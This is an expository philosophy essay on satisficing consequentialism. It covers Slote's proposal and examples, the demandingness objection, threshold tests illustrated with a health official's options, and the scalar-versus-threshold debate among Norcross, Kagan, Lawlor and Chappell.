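# Satisficing Consequentialism and Permitted Bands Below the Best Outcome

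## What is satisficing consequentialism, and why did Slote propose it?

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. In its standard form, maximizing act-consequentialism, an act is right only if no available alternative has a better outcome, judged impartially. The impartial value of an outcome is how good it is when everyone's good counts equally, so a stranger's broken leg matters as much as the agent's own.

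Satisficing consequentialism holds that an act is right if its outcome is good enough, whether or not it is the best available. The American philosopher Michael Slote proposed the view in a 1984 symposium paper called "Satisficing Consequentialism" and defended it at greater length a year later in the third chapter of his book *Common-Sense Morality and Consequentialism*. The theory has always been unpopular, though the worry that motivates it is harder to reject. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, reports that philosophers have widely rejected the theory for more than twenty years.

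### The demandingness objection

Suppose a woman with a good salary has $1,000 to spare each month and could give it to a charity that feeds people in a famine. The money matters little to her and a great deal to them, so maximizing act-consequentialism requires her to give it unless she could do even more good with it some other way. She must keep giving until a further gift would harm her as much as it would help anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, drawing on Peter Singer's 1972 argument about famine relief, notes that by then she may have reduced herself to the recipients' level of welfare. The same reasoning applies to her time. Spending an evening watching television is wrong if she could do more good at the food bank, and working at the food bank is wrong if she could do still more good by delivering medical aid abroad.

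Many people think this is too much. Liam Murphy, whom Case quotes in *Rethinking Demandingness*, wrote that such demands "strike just about everyone as absurd". The demandingness objection is that a moral view requires more sacrifice from the agent than is reasonable.

Three terms make the complaint more exact. An act is required if not doing it would be wrong, and permissible if doing it is not wrong. An act is supererogatory if it is better than what is required, so that doing it is good but not doing it is not wrong. Most people would say that the woman is required to give something, and that selling her house to give more would be supererogatory. A maximizer cannot call selling the house supererogatory. If one act has the best outcome, that act is required and every other act is wrong. If several acts tie for best, she may choose any of them, but no act is better than what is required.

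Consequentialists have often responded without changing their theory. Some argue that it demands less in practice than it seems, because people know far more about what will help their family and friends than about what will help distant strangers. This is partly right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a well-off person can hardly doubt that $1,000 would do more for the starving than for her own household. Others accept that morality is demanding and deny that this is a flaw. Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond gives them some support. If you must ruin your clothes to save the child, it is hard to see why you may keep the money the clothes cost when it would save a child elsewhere. But the example doesn't show that you must always do the most good you can, since few people are sure that you must give up both your legs to save the child.

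Slote changed the theory instead. There are broadly two ways to do this: weaken the duty to promote the good, or keep the duty and weigh something against it, usually the cost to the agent. Satisficing weakens the duty without considering the size of the agent's sacrifice, which is a problem if the aim was to answer the demandingness objection. Suppose an outcome is good enough when the agent does two thirds of the most good she can. If the most she can do is save six people, and she would die doing so, she need not save all six, but she may still have to die saving four. Case goes further and argues that satisficing consequentialism is no less demanding than maximizing consequentialism.

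So if relief from sacrifice had been Slote's main argument, it would have been a poor one. His examples show that it was not.

### Satisficing before Slote

Slote took the word "satisficing" from Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea in the 1950s as an account of how people and firms make decisions. Byron explains in the essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* that Simon was reacting against standard decision theory, which tells an agent to put a number on every possible outcome of every available act, weight each number by the outcome's probability, and choose the act with the highest total. Simon thought no human being could do this in a typical situation. His alternative sorts outcomes into only two groups, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and allows any act whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

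Byron gives the example of a man at the races who can keep his $10, bet it on a horse that would return $50, or bet it on a long shot that would return $250. The man considers winning more than $100 satisfactory, and also losing his $10, since he would at least have had his chance. He considers not betting, or winning only $50, unsatisfactory. Under Simon's rule, he bets on the long shot because it is the only choice that cannot end in an unsatisfactory result, and he can decide this without estimating any probabilities.

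The same rule can tell people when to stop looking. Someone choosing a wine for dinner does not know every bottle in the shop, and may sensibly buy the first suitable one. A maximizer can accept this, because searching takes time, and once the lost time is counted, buying the first suitable bottle may well be the best thing to do.

Simon did not recommend knowingly buying the worse of two bottles at the same price because it is good enough. If his satisficing firm knows of several options that meet or exceed its aspiration level, it takes the best of them.

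In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, two lectures given at Stanford, Slote (1985) says that he is going beyond the economists. He illustrates this with a man selling his house. In the economists' version, the seller asks for a price he considers good and does not try to find out whether he could get more. He turns nobody down. In Slote's version, the seller has a firm bid that he thinks is good enough. The buyer believes the seller is out of town and expects no answer for several days. The seller's agent advises him to wait and see whether a higher offer comes in, since he risks nothing by doing so. The seller accepts the bid at once. He has passed up the option with the better expected result, and search costs do not explain why.

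If the seller had firm offers of both $80,000 and $90,000, however, Slote sees no reason why he should not take the $90,000. Holding out for more money can look like "grubbing", but accepting money already offered is not grubbing, and the seller can never be certain that he will not need the extra $10,000. A moderate person therefore turns down a sure gain only in rather special cases, where the gain is trivial or it is certain that he will never need it.

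Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, argues that defenders and critics of satisficing are often talking about different things. He considers only what he calls transparent situations, in which the agent knows all her options and how they rank. She may still choose less than the best in either of two ways, and the distinction between them matters for almost everything that follows.

The more common way is motivated submaximization, in which the agent wants as much of the good as she can get but chooses less than the best because some other consideration, such as a cost to her, favours doing so. Tucker lists the usual candidates. She may have special ties to her family. The best option may violate somebody's rights. Two goods may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Or there may be no best option, as when a genie offers her any level of well-being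 she names and she could always have named a higher one.

Satisficing proper needs no such pull. The satisficer aims at a certain amount of the good, less than the most she can get, purely for its own sake. She picks the lesser option because it meets that aim.

Suppose two donors each send $500 to famine relief when they could have sent $1,000. The first is keeping the remaining $500 for her son's dental treatment. The second has no plans for the money and would not miss it, but stops at $500 because that does enough good. The first donor is a motivated submaximizer, and if anything justifies her choice, it is the importance of paying for the treatment. Only the second donor is satisficing, and his only defence is that the result is good enough. Tucker thinks it is widely accepted that motivated submaximization can be appropriate. Whether satisficing can be appropriate is disputed, and he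 thinks most published defences of "satisficing" actually defend motivated submaximization.

### Slote's examples

Slote argues by analogy. People can rationally take less than the best for themselves, he thinks, and ordinary morality allows them something similar when they act for others. If that is right, a consequentialist can build the permission into the theory, and hold that an act is right if and only if its consequences are good enough compared with those of the other acts open to the agent. (Whether "good enough" should mean a fixed level or a certain closeness to the best is a separate problem.)

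The simplest example is turning down a free snack. It is mid-afternoon, and after a good lunch you are neither hungry nor completely full. Your employer keeps a refrigerator of free snacks next to your desk, and you know you would enjoy one. You are not dieting, saving your appetite for dinner, or too busy to get up. You don't take one because you are fine as you are. Slote thinks that most of us often make choices like this and that there is nothing irrational about them.

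A critic may answer that a snack you do not want is not a good thing for you, so you have given up nothing. Slote concedes that the good is so small that it is hard to be sure whether you have, and turns to a case with higher stakes. The hero of a fairy tale gets a single wish and asks for enough money to keep himself and his family comfortable for the rest of their lives. He could have asked for far more and knows he would be better off with more, but if asked whether he is sure, he repeats his request. Slote observes that fairy tales are full of lessons about human folly but do not usually present this sort of wish as foolish.

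The case depends on a distinction between what a person wants and what is good for him, which Slote defends by pointing to self-sacrifice. If whatever someone most wanted were best for him, a man who knowingly died for others would have been serving his own interests, which nobody should believe. By the same reasoning, extra wealth can be good for the hero even though he doesn't want it.

In the 1984 paper, Slote applies the idea to morality with the example of a motel owner. A family's car breaks down outside her motel late in the evening. They cannot pay for a room, so she gives them one for free. She chooses a room that is good enough, without working out which of the vacant rooms would be best for them. Most people would say she has behaved well, and few would say she has wronged the family by not finding them the best room.

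None of these people avoids a sacrifice by stopping short of the best. The office worker could open the refrigerator, and the hero could name a larger sum, without giving anything up, and their modest choices leave them worse off. The motel owner has already given away a room, and giving away a better one would be no greater sacrifice. Slote intends this, and in the Stanford lectures he describes the moral cases he has in mind as ones where doing more good for others involves no relative sacrifice by the agent and breaks no moral rule, such as a rule against lying. The permission he defends therefore rests on moderation and cannot be compensation for a burden.

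Slote uses "moderation" to mean a habit of being content with a reasonable amount, for its own sake. The Epicureans also advised modest desires, but as a means to a more pleasant life overall. Unlike an ascetic, who tries to have little, Slote's moderate person wants to be well off, up to a point, and past that point stops wanting more.

Slote finds two reasons that such a person might give. The first is that he does not need the extra good. To show that lack of need can be a reason in its own right, Slote asks why someone who could have two free copies of the morning paper would normally take one. A second copy would make him neither better nor worse off, yet "I don't need two" is a sensible answer. The second reason is that his present state is already satisfactory. For example, a nervous hotel employee offers to swap the newspaper a guest is reading for a fresh copy. The copies are equally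 good and the guest does need a paper, but he says that he is fine with the one he has.

In both newspaper cases nothing is at stake for the person's well-being, so one might object that lack of need can only break ties. Slote compares this with the role that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave to equality, which could decide between two acts only if they produced the same total happiness. Slote finds that position unstable because, if equality matters at all, he sees no reason why it should matter only in ties. He thinks the same of lack of need. But the comparison supports less than he wants. If lack of need has some independent weight, it can outweigh a small gain, but it hardly follows that it can outweigh a fortune.

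Slote also tries to show that moderation is admirable. People who must always have the best seem to him needy and unspontaneous, and we tend to feel a little sorry for them. Byron reports that David Schmidtz, another contributor to the debate, doubts this argument because being satisfied is not the same as being moderate. A man may regard three dozen cookies as a satisfactory serving. Slote anticipated a version of this problem in a note, where he credits Peter Railton with observing that someone who will settle only for a very high level of satisfaction is not moderate in his desires. Slote sets such people aside. That is reasonable as a definition, but it means that showing moderation to be admirable is not enough to show that satisficing is.

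### Pettit's reply

Philip Pettit was Slote's partner in the 1984 symposium, and in the Stanford lectures Slote takes up two of his criticisms.

One objection to the fairy tale example is that the hero may be afraid of offending whoever is granting the wish, or afraid that great wealth would corrupt or bore him. He would then be seeking the best for himself, on a broader view of what is good for him, and would not be a satisficer. Slote agrees that some people ask for less for such reasons, but he sees no reason to insist that everybody does. He compares this insistence to the old dogma that every apparently unselfish act is really selfish. Slote seems to be right here, because the example is his and he can stipulate that the hero has no such fears.

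Pettit's other criticism is more fundamental. The hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, namely that it is good, but he has no reason to choose it over great wealth, which is better. According to Pettit, that makes the choice irrational.

Slote first denies that a rational choice always needs a reason of this comparative kind. If it did, Buridan's ass would starve between two equally good bales of hay. Slote adds a story that the British politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes at a party looking for a reason to take the left-hand staircase instead of the right. But in both examples the options are equally good, so choosing either one doesn't go against a comparative reason. The hero does choose against one, because by Slote's own description great wealth would be better for him, and so far he has no reason to choose less.

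His second answer is stronger. A moderate person does have a comparative reason, which is that great wealth is much more than he needs. A maximizer will be unmoved by such a reason, but Slote replies that an egoist is also unmoved by reasons of honour, and nobody concludes that those are illusions.

This may well rescue the hero from the charge of irrationality, but it also changes what he is an example of. If "more than I need" counts against the extra wealth, he is choosing less than the best for a reason, which is motivated submaximization. Tucker reads Slote this way. In Slote's 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*, as Tucker describes it, the moderate person has a standing reason to choose what is best for her and does choose it when nothing weighs against it. Lack of need does weigh against it. Slote therefore ends up accepting something close to Pettit's principle and arguing that his examples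 satisfy it.

A defender of satisficing proper would have to reject the principle itself, and Tucker explains how. Some reasons have requiring strength, which means that failing to act on them is inappropriate unless something opposes them. Others have only justifying strength, which makes an act appropriate without making the alternatives inappropriate. Suppose the prospect of a better life has both kinds of strength for someone who is badly off, but only justifying strength for someone already doing well. Then the hero may accept the fortune or decline it, and he needs no opposing reason to decline. Tucker argues that critics have mostly assumed, rather than shown, that no reasons work like this. He does not claim to have shown that some do, and he calls the result a kind of stalemate.

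The snack and wish examples are still fairly good evidence that a sensible person may take less than the best for himself. They do not show whether he needs a countervailing reason to do so, because they fit either account equally well. This is Tucker's conclusion, and it seems right.

The motel owner's choice is harder to defend. Going through a list of vacancies takes time, so the story may only show that it is all right to stop looking. To test Slote's claim, suppose she knows that a nicer room next door is empty, that no one else wants it, and that it would be no more trouble to her, but she still gives the family the plainer one. It is much less clear that she has done nothing wrong. Appealing to moderation doesn't help her much either. The hero is entitled to waive a benefit of his own, but the motel owner is waiving the family's benefit, and they may not share her modest tastes. If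 she says that they don't *need* the better room, they could reasonably answer that they would have liked it.

A further difficulty is that Slote, in a footnote to the lectures, describes the moderate person's reasons as self-regarding, non-moral and non-consequentialist. Such reasons suit a theory of how to live one's own life, but they are an odd foundation for a theory on which consequences alone decide what is morally right.

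The examples may also depend on the kind of good they involve. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka finds one form of satisficing very attractive for subjective values, such as happiness, and thinks Slote's examples illustrate this. But he warns that a principle can be plausible for one sort of value and not for another. For example, we can at least understand why Nietzsche wanted society to promote the excellence of its few most excellent members, but nobody thinks society should promote the happiness of its few happiest members. Similarly, the idea of having enough comfort is familiar, but it would take another argument to show that some number of lives saved is enough when one more could be saved without any sacrifice.

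### Slote's later position

Ben Bradley, who published a well-known critique of satisficing consequentialism in 2006, says that Slote has abandoned the view, and Slote's later work supports this. In his 1985 lectures, Slote still recommended it and claimed that it had distinct advantages over maximizing forms of consequentialism. By 2001, when he published *Morals from Motives*, he held that whether an act is right depends on its motive, not on whether its consequences are good enough. *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics* (2011) summarizes the book as saying that an act is right if and only if it comes from a good motive, or at least does not come from a bad one. The same article questions whether this is an account of permissible and obligatory action at all. *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* quotes Slote as saying that the moral status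 of acts is "entirely derivative" from the assessment of motives and character.

Slote's interest in satisficing as a form of rational choice lasted longer. In *Two Views of Satisficing*, Slote (2004) contrasts two opinions about settling for less. The common one is that it makes sense only as a means to doing best overall, and the other is that it can be rational in itself. He calls the second "decidedly the minority view" and leaves the debate to others.

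## What counts as good enough, and is any cut-off arbitrary?

Slote's work suggests two different answers to how good an outcome has to be. In his fairy-tale example, the hero has enough because he will be comfortable for life, however much more he could have wished for. But under Slote's definition, whether an act is right depends on how its consequences compare with those of the other acts open to the agent, so the same outcome could be good enough in one situation but not in another.

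Hurka distinguishes two kinds of satisficing in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*. In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it reaches a fixed level of value, whatever the alternatives. In comparative satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. Hurka finds claims of both kinds in Slote.

Suppose an aid worker can improve conditions in a village, and 50 on some scale counts as good enough. If the village stands at 10 and she could raise it to 60, the absolute and comparative views both let her stop short of the best. If it stands at 10 and she could raise it only to 40, the absolute view requires her to do everything she can, as a maximizer would, while the comparative view still lets her stop a little below 40. If it stands at 60 and she could raise it to 100, the absolute view requires nothing of her, while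 the comparative view requires her to bring about a reasonable share of the improvement. So neither view is more lenient in every case.

### Four tests on one set of options

Ben Bradley's "Against Satisficing Consequentialism" (2006) turns these ideas into exact tests. Let M be the value of the agent's best option and m the value of the worst.

On the fixed-level test, an act is right if its outcome is worth at least a set number n. This test needs a further clause requiring the agent to do the best she can when no outcome reaches n. On the fraction test, an act is right if its outcome falls short of M by no more than f × (M − m), where M and m are the values of the best and worst outcomes and f is a set fraction. On the fixed-distance test, an act is right if its outcome is worth at least M − d, where d is a set number. A combined view uses the fixed-level test together with one of the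 two comparative tests. In its permissive form, an act is right if it passes either test.

Suppose a health official has a fixed budget and five ways to spend it, which would cure 0, 20, 60, 90 or 100 people, and each cure is worth 1. A fixed level of 50 permits the options worth 60, 90 and 100. A fraction of one third permits only 90 and 100, because the gap between the best and worst options is 100, so an option may fall short of the best by about 33. A fixed distance of 30 permits the same two options.

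If the disease were more widespread and every value were multiplied by 1,000, the official could cure up to 100,000 people. The fixed-level cut-off would then permit everything except curing nobody. The fraction would permit the same two options as before, and the fixed distance would permit only the best.

The final example uses the original numbers but adds a sixth option, infecting 200 healthy people, which is worth −200. The gap between best and worst grows from 100 to 300, so an option may now fall short of the best by up to 100, and the fraction test permits every option worth 0 or more.

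| Test | Original options | Every value × 1,000 | Original options plus −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 50 | 60, 90, 100 | 20,000 and above | 60, 90, 100 |
| One third of the gap | 90, 100 | 90,000 and 100,000 | 0 and above |
| Fixed distance of 30 | 90, 100 | 100,000 only | 90, 100 |
| Either the fixed level or one third of the gap | 60, 90, 100 | 20,000 and above | 0 and above |

The multiplication stands for a real change in the stakes. If it were only a change of units, like going from metres to millimetres, the level and the distance would change with it and nothing would follow. Because 20,000 cures is far above the fixed level of 50, the official may leave 80,000 people ill whom she could have cured with the same budget. It is hard to believe that a number chosen for small emergencies should also apply to large ones.

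A fixed distance, by contrast, becomes proportionally stricter as more is at stake, which seems right. But if every value is divided by 10, so that the options are worth 0, 2, 6, 9 and 10, a distance of 30 permits all of them, including doing nothing. Small losses add up. An official who faces a thousand such choices and cures nobody each time leaves 10,000 people ill without ever doing anything wrong by this standard. That is a problem for anyone who defends the standard on the ground that small losses are too trivial to matter morally.

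The fraction test seems to do best with the first five options but does worst once the sixth is added. Curing nobody was wrong when the official had five options, and it can't become permissible merely because she could also have infected 200 people. Almost anyone can also do something terrible on almost any day, such as driving into a crowd, so the gap between best and worst is nearly always very wide. A test that measures shortfalls against that gap would permit most of what people ordinarily do, however little good it does.

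Hurka's own wording avoids this. He speaks of a reasonable percentage of the largest *improvement* the agent can make, so the measurement starts from how things now stand and the −200 no longer matters. This version seems better, but it needs a baseline, either the present state of things or what would happen if the agent did nothing, and that isn't always easy to identify. If the village is getting worse by itself, an agent who holds it steady has achieved a great deal compared with doing nothing, but has improved nothing compared with the present.

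Vallentyne (2006), in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, mentions further possibilities without choosing among them. One is a percentage of the maximum, such as 80%, which in the original example again permits 90 and 100. This works only when the best outcome has positive value. If the best option is worth −10, 80% of the maximum is −8, which no option reaches. Another is a percentile, so that an act is right if it is at least as good as 80% of the options. This also permits 90 and 100, but it depends on how one counts options. If the official has five more ways of wasting the money, each curing nobody, there are ten options, and curing 60 people becomes permissible because it is at least as good as eight of them.

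All these tests apply to the value that comes from the agent's choice. Bradley also discusses versions that apply to the whole resulting situation or to the welfare of each person in it. If the official's country contains 1,000 units of value before she acts, and the level for situations is 500, she may cure nobody, because the country will be well above the level anyway. A country of contented people with one person in agony could also pass, because only the total counts. Requiring each person to reach a level avoids that, but it needs a further rule for the common case in which the agent cannot get everyone there.

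### Contentment, pain and achievement

Hurka warns that a principle can suit one kind of value and not another. This suggests that we can't choose between an absolute and a comparative standard without asking what the good is.

Hurka distinguishes subjective values, such as pleasure, happiness and the satisfaction of desire, from objective or perfectionist ones, such as knowledge, achievement and virtue, which are supposed to be good for a person however much or little she enjoys them. An absolute level of "good enough" fits subjective values well. Slote's office worker need not fetch herself a snack, and Hurka adds that a bystander need not fetch her one either, though he would have to help if she were miserable. Once people are reasonably happy, Hurka thinks, no one is morally required to make them ecstatic.

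Hurka rejects the comparative standard for the same values because of what it implies about pain. Suppose a man is in intense pain and you can relieve all of it without giving anything up. If being reasonably close to the best is good enough, you do no wrong by relieving most of the pain and leaving the rest. Similarly, if many people are in pain and you could help them all, you do no wrong by helping only most of them. Hurka finds both results unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree. The health official who cures 90 people when the same money would cure 100 is in the same position, and on the original numbers her choice passes every test in the table, including the fixed level of 50. An absolute level gives the right answer about pain only if it applies to each person's contentment and not to the total, because anyone in intense pain is below any plausible level of contentment.

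It is less clear that the absolute level handles mild pain. A woman who is happy with her life has a headache, and you have an aspirin you don't need. If the level applies to her overall happiness, she is well above it, so you may keep the aspirin. That seems wrong, or at least more doubtful than declining to bring her a chocolate bar. Perhaps a person's claim to our help depends not only on how she is doing overall, but also on whether something is bad for her.

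Hurka reverses his verdict for achievement. He assumes each person has some duty to develop her talents as an end in itself. But a Bach or an Einstein could reach any ordinary threshold of achievement with a small effort, and an absolute level implies that such a person has no duty to do more. One could raise the threshold until it was hard even for Bach to reach, but then most people would never reach it, so it would not limit their duty. Hurka thinks the duty to develop one's talents applies to the most gifted at least as much as to anyone else, and may well be stronger for them.

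An obvious reply is that we want Bach to go on composing because we want the music. Hurka agrees that such reasons exist but thinks we can set them aside, and that the remaining reasons are not weakest for the most talented. A comparative standard does better here than an absolute one because it leaves Bach and Einstein with some duty, but Hurka thinks maximizing does better still.

Hurka finds the same contrast in ordinary language. We tell people to be happy, not to be as happy as they can be. But he points out that the Olympic motto is not "Reasonably fast, reasonably high, reasonably strong." Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, has called happiness a satiable value, one whose demands can be completely met. Hurka, however, allows that a happy person could be happier, but claims that nobody has a duty to make her so.

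The linguistic evidence is weak, as Hurka more or less admits when he mentions the many utilitarians who want the *greatest* happiness of the greatest number. He claims only that the balance of intuitions favours a different principle for each kind of value. The Bach case is better evidence, but it will persuade only readers who believe in a duty to develop one's talents for its own sake. Someone who thinks that a gifted pianist may give up the piano for gardening, provided nobody was relying on her, will see no difference between achievement and contentment that needs explaining.

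If Hurka is right, though, every test in the table faces a difficulty. Each assigns an outcome one number and passes the outcome if that number is high enough. But an outcome usually contains contentment, knowledge, pain and achievement, and if a cut-off suits contentment but not the others, no single cut-off for the total can be correct.

### Choices with no best option

An absolute level has one apparent advantage over maximizing, which shows in the case of the genie who grants whatever amount of well-being a person names. She could always have named more, so maximizing act-consequentialism implies that she acts wrongly whatever she names. The comparative tests can't help, because there is no best option to measure a distance from. An absolute level permits her to name any amount that reaches it, which seems sensible.

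The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius pointed out that this advantage is limited, because options may improve without end and still never reach the fixed level. Suppose the genie's offers are worth 24, 36, 42, 45 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 48, and the fixed level is 50. No offer reaches 50, and no offer is the best. The fixed-level test then implies that every choice is wrong, as maximizing did for the original genie.

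A satisficer could fix this by measuring from 48, the value the offers approach. With a fixed distance of 10, every offer from 42 up would be permissible. A combined view that used the level when the options rise without limit, and the distance when they do not, would then always permit something.

But a maximizer can also allow for cases with no best option. She can hold that an agent must take the best option when there is one and something good enough when there isn't. Such cases show that a moral theory needs some tolerance when there is no best option, but they don't settle whether an official who could cure 100 people may cure only 60. Nor is a fixed level obviously right in the genie case. If the well-being were going to other people, and the agent could as easily say "fifty million" as "fifty", it would be strange to tell her that fifty was all right.

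### Is any line arbitrary?

The numbers 50, 30 and one third have so far had no justification. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues that none is available, because a consequentialist has no basis for drawing the line between right and wrong anywhere. On his scalar view, a name he takes from Slote, consequentialism ranks the available acts as better or worse, and by how much, but does not classify any of them as required, permissible or wrong.

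In his main example, everyone well off must give at least 10% of their income to charity. Smith is hesitating between giving 9% and 10%, and Jones, who has the same income, between 11% and 12%. The extra percentage point is $5,000 in each case and would do the same good. Under the 10% rule, Smith would act wrongly by giving the smaller amount, while Jones would exceed the requirement either way. Yet a utilitarian with time to persuade only one of them has no reason to pick Smith over Jones.

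In a second version, the cut-off is $10,000. Smith is deciding whether to give $10,000 or $9,000, and Jones whether to give $9,000 or $7,999. Persuading Smith to give the larger amount prevents a wrong and raises an extra $1,000. Persuading Jones to do so raises an extra $1,001 but prevents no wrong, since he will fall short either way. Norcross says no utilitarian would think it more important to persuade Smith. If the difference between right and wrong cannot outweigh even one dollar, it seems to have no weight.

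Norcross thinks that the maximizing cut-off is arbitrary too. Singling out the best option is like singling out the winner of a race, which we do by convention even when the margin is tiny. We also give medals to the first three runners, and could as easily honour those three equally. Slote had pointed out that maximizing has a mirror image, a view on which only the worst option is wrong. The worst option is as clearly defined as the best, but nobody is tempted to draw the line between right and wrong there.

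The zero point between good and bad is the one other natural place for a line. Norcross allows that this distinction is real, since a state of affairs is good if the lives in it contain, on balance, experiences that are better than no experience. But he denies that crossing zero matters much in itself. Suppose one god is choosing between creating a world worth +1 and one worth −1, and another is choosing between +1 and +1 billion. If you could speak to only one of them, you should speak to the second, because that choice makes a far larger difference to the value of the outcome.

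Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, replies that ranking acts is compatible with drawing a line through the ranking. A maximizer who thinks that giving $500 and giving $100 are both wrong can still hold that giving $100 is worse. Kagan also finds the Smith and Jones case puzzling, because if more giving always does more good, a maximizer would never have said that 10% was enough. He repairs the case by supposing that the most useful gift is 15% for Jones and 10% for Smith, and that anything less fails to do enough good. Persuading Smith then turns a wrong act into a right one, while persuading Jones doesn't.

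Kagan accepts that, in his repaired version of the example, a consequentialist bystander has no extra reason to persuade Smith. But the line may still matter to Smith, because he can use it to judge whether he is making a mistake. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, similarly concludes that Norcross's example shows that the consequentialist doesn't *care* about permissibility, not that there is no such thing.

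Kagan and Lawlor seem right about this. A teacher who cares only about how much her pupils learn will spend a spare hour with whoever will learn the most from it, even if another pupil is one mark short of passing. Her choice doesn't show that there is no pass mark. But Norcross could answer that the pass mark illustrates his point, since an examination board has to set one and could have set it elsewhere.

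The charge of arbitrariness combines two complaints. The first is that no exact line can be justified, so it is absurd for giving $10,000 to be right and giving $9,999 to be wrong. This complaint isn't very serious, because words such as "tall" and "rich" have no exact boundary either, and a satisficer can say that right shades into wrong over a range. The second is that the theory gives no basis for placing that range even roughly, whether around 10%, 40% or 90% of the good one could do. Appealing to vagueness doesn't answer this complaint. Kagan replies that people who disagree about which acts are mistakes may be disagreeing about something real, and Lawlor likewise denies that Norcross can show that every threshold must be arbitrary. Norcross may be unable to show this, but a satisficer who proposes a particular threshold still needs to explain why it is there, and the values of the outcomes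 alone do not provide an explanation.

### Can a ranking guide action?

On the scalar view, a person who asks what she ought to do gets a list of her options ranked from best to worst. Lawlor grants that such a list can guide her to some extent, but he rejects Norcross's claim that we could abolish the notion of "ought" without seriously undermining morality's ability to guide action. At most, he concedes that the scalar view is the most honest form of consequentialism, because its defenders do not pretend to care about permissibility.

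In "The Rights and Wrongs of Consequentialism" (2010), Brian McElwee argues that a consequentialist can give up the claim that people are obliged to do what is best and still hold that they have most reason to do it. Someone who knows what she has most reason to do does not lack guidance. McElwee still rejects Norcross's theory, because he thinks we need the concept of obligation to mark the acts for which guilt and blame are appropriate. In *Right and Wrong* (2022), he uses the word "demoralising" for the project of removing obligation, permissibility and impermissibility from ethical thought.

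The list is enough for the health official who wants to do the most good. She learns from it that she should choose the option that cures 100 people, and the word "ought" would add nothing. But someone who wants to do only her duty learns nothing from it. Slote considered this objection in 1985 and was inclined to blame the agent, since a person whose only moral aim is to do the minimum has poor moral motivation.

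I think most people would say that a ranking of options is not enough for the woman with $1,000 to spare each month. She is willing to give, perhaps more than her neighbours do, and she wants to know when she may stop with a clear conscience. From the ranking she learns only that giving more is better until another gift would do more harm than good, which she already knew. Lawlor is right that she loses something without a cut-off, though McElwee may be right that the loss is better described as not knowing when she would be to blame.

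Norcross's *Morality by degrees* (2020) has since offered her a substitute. It keeps the purely scalar theory at the fundamental level but explains how words like "right" and "permissible" work in conversation. Roughly, as Kagan reports it, an act is wrong if its results are worse than those of some alternative that the context makes relevant. Giving $100 may count as right among people who give nothing and wrong among people who give half their income. This explains how we use the words, but it doesn't help the woman decide, since she could change the answer by joining a different group. Kagan adds that in some conversations the account will be as demanding as maximizing.

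*Degrees and Demands*, another response to Norcross's book, supports the claim that moral reasons come in degrees but rejects the claim that morality makes no demands. It argues that demands themselves sometimes come in degrees. A satisficer could accept this. The demand to do better would then grow stronger over a range of worsening outcomes, with no single point at which an act becomes wrong.

### Keeping all three verdicts

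Chappell (2020), in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, thinks that maximizers, satisficers and scalar consequentialists have been answering different questions. We should ask what the line between right and wrong is supposed to tell us before we ask where it falls. If "right" names a property that we cannot explain in other terms, Chappell agrees with Norcross that a consequentialist has no basis for drawing the line anywhere, but "right" could mean other things.

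The scalar view is correct about the strength of our moral reasons. The better an outcome, the more reason there is to produce it, with no jump at any point. The maximizer is correct about one sense of "ought", in which a person ought to do whatever she has most reason to do. The satisficer is correct about obligation, which Chappell connects with blame. An act violates an obligation when it falls below a minimum of decency and so warrants resentment or guilt.

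An official who cures 90 people when she could have cured 100 may have had more reason to cure them all, and in that sense made the wrong choice. Whether she violated an obligation depends on what her choice shows about her concern for the patients. If curing the last ten would have meant working through the night, she may have shown enough concern. If it would have taken no extra effort, she probably didn't. She cures 90 people in both cases, so a test based only on outcomes cannot distinguish them.

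Norcross objects that explaining wrongness by blame is circular if "blameworthy" means that other people *ought* to blame the agent. Chappell answers by distinguishing useful blame from deserved blame. If a demon rewarded us for blaming a person who had done the best possible thing, blaming her would be useful, but she still wouldn't deserve it. Similarly, it can be useful to look frightened when there is nothing to be afraid of.

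This gives the satisficer two ways to set the threshold without picking a number. She can compare the agent's moral reasons with the agent's other reasons, and set the threshold where the agent's own interests are weighty enough to justify refusing to do better. Or she can start from an account of blame, and set it by how much effort a decently concerned person would be willing to make. Neither method derives the threshold from the outcomes themselves, and Chappell acknowledges that both draw on resources beyond the core of consequentialism.

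I think the result favors Norcross more than Chappell says it does. The original proposal was that an act is right because its *consequences* are good enough. If the costs to the agent or the quality of her concern have to settle what "enough" means, then Norcross was correct that the goodness of the consequences can't make an act right by itself.

### Does a lower line make morality less demanding?

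Any cut-off below the best is appealing partly because it seems less demanding. Case denies that it is, and the denial depends on what it means for a moral theory to be demanding.

The requirements view, as Case calls it, holds that a theory is demanding if it requires burdensome acts. Lowering the cut-off makes a theory less demanding in this sense, and abolishing requirements makes it not demanding at all. Case prefers the reasons view, which holds that a theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. He imagines an onerous law that nobody enforces and everybody considers useless, but that no one has bothered to repeal. The law still requires a great deal, but it would be odd to worry about how demanding it is. Case concludes that an extreme morality troubles people because of the thought that they have decisive reason to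 obey it.

If this objection is right, Norcross faces a dilemma. Critics complain that the scalar view cannot forbid murder, and Norcross answers that the badness of an outcome gives as much reason to avoid it as wrongness would. The scalar view then gives decisive reason not to murder for profit. But because that reason comes from the outcomes, the view also gives a person decisive reason to hand over all her disposable income for famine relief. This leaves her no better off than under maximizing consequentialism, which requires her to give the money.

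Sally can buy Susan either of two birthday presents at the same price, but one would give Susan 25 more units of pleasure. Even if any present would be more than Sally is obliged to give, the satisficer and the scalar theorist agree that this one is better by exactly that amount. They disagree only about options below the threshold, which the satisficer calls wrong and the scalar theorist calls very bad. Unless "wrong" adds some force that "very bad" lacks, they may agree completely about what people have most reason to do.

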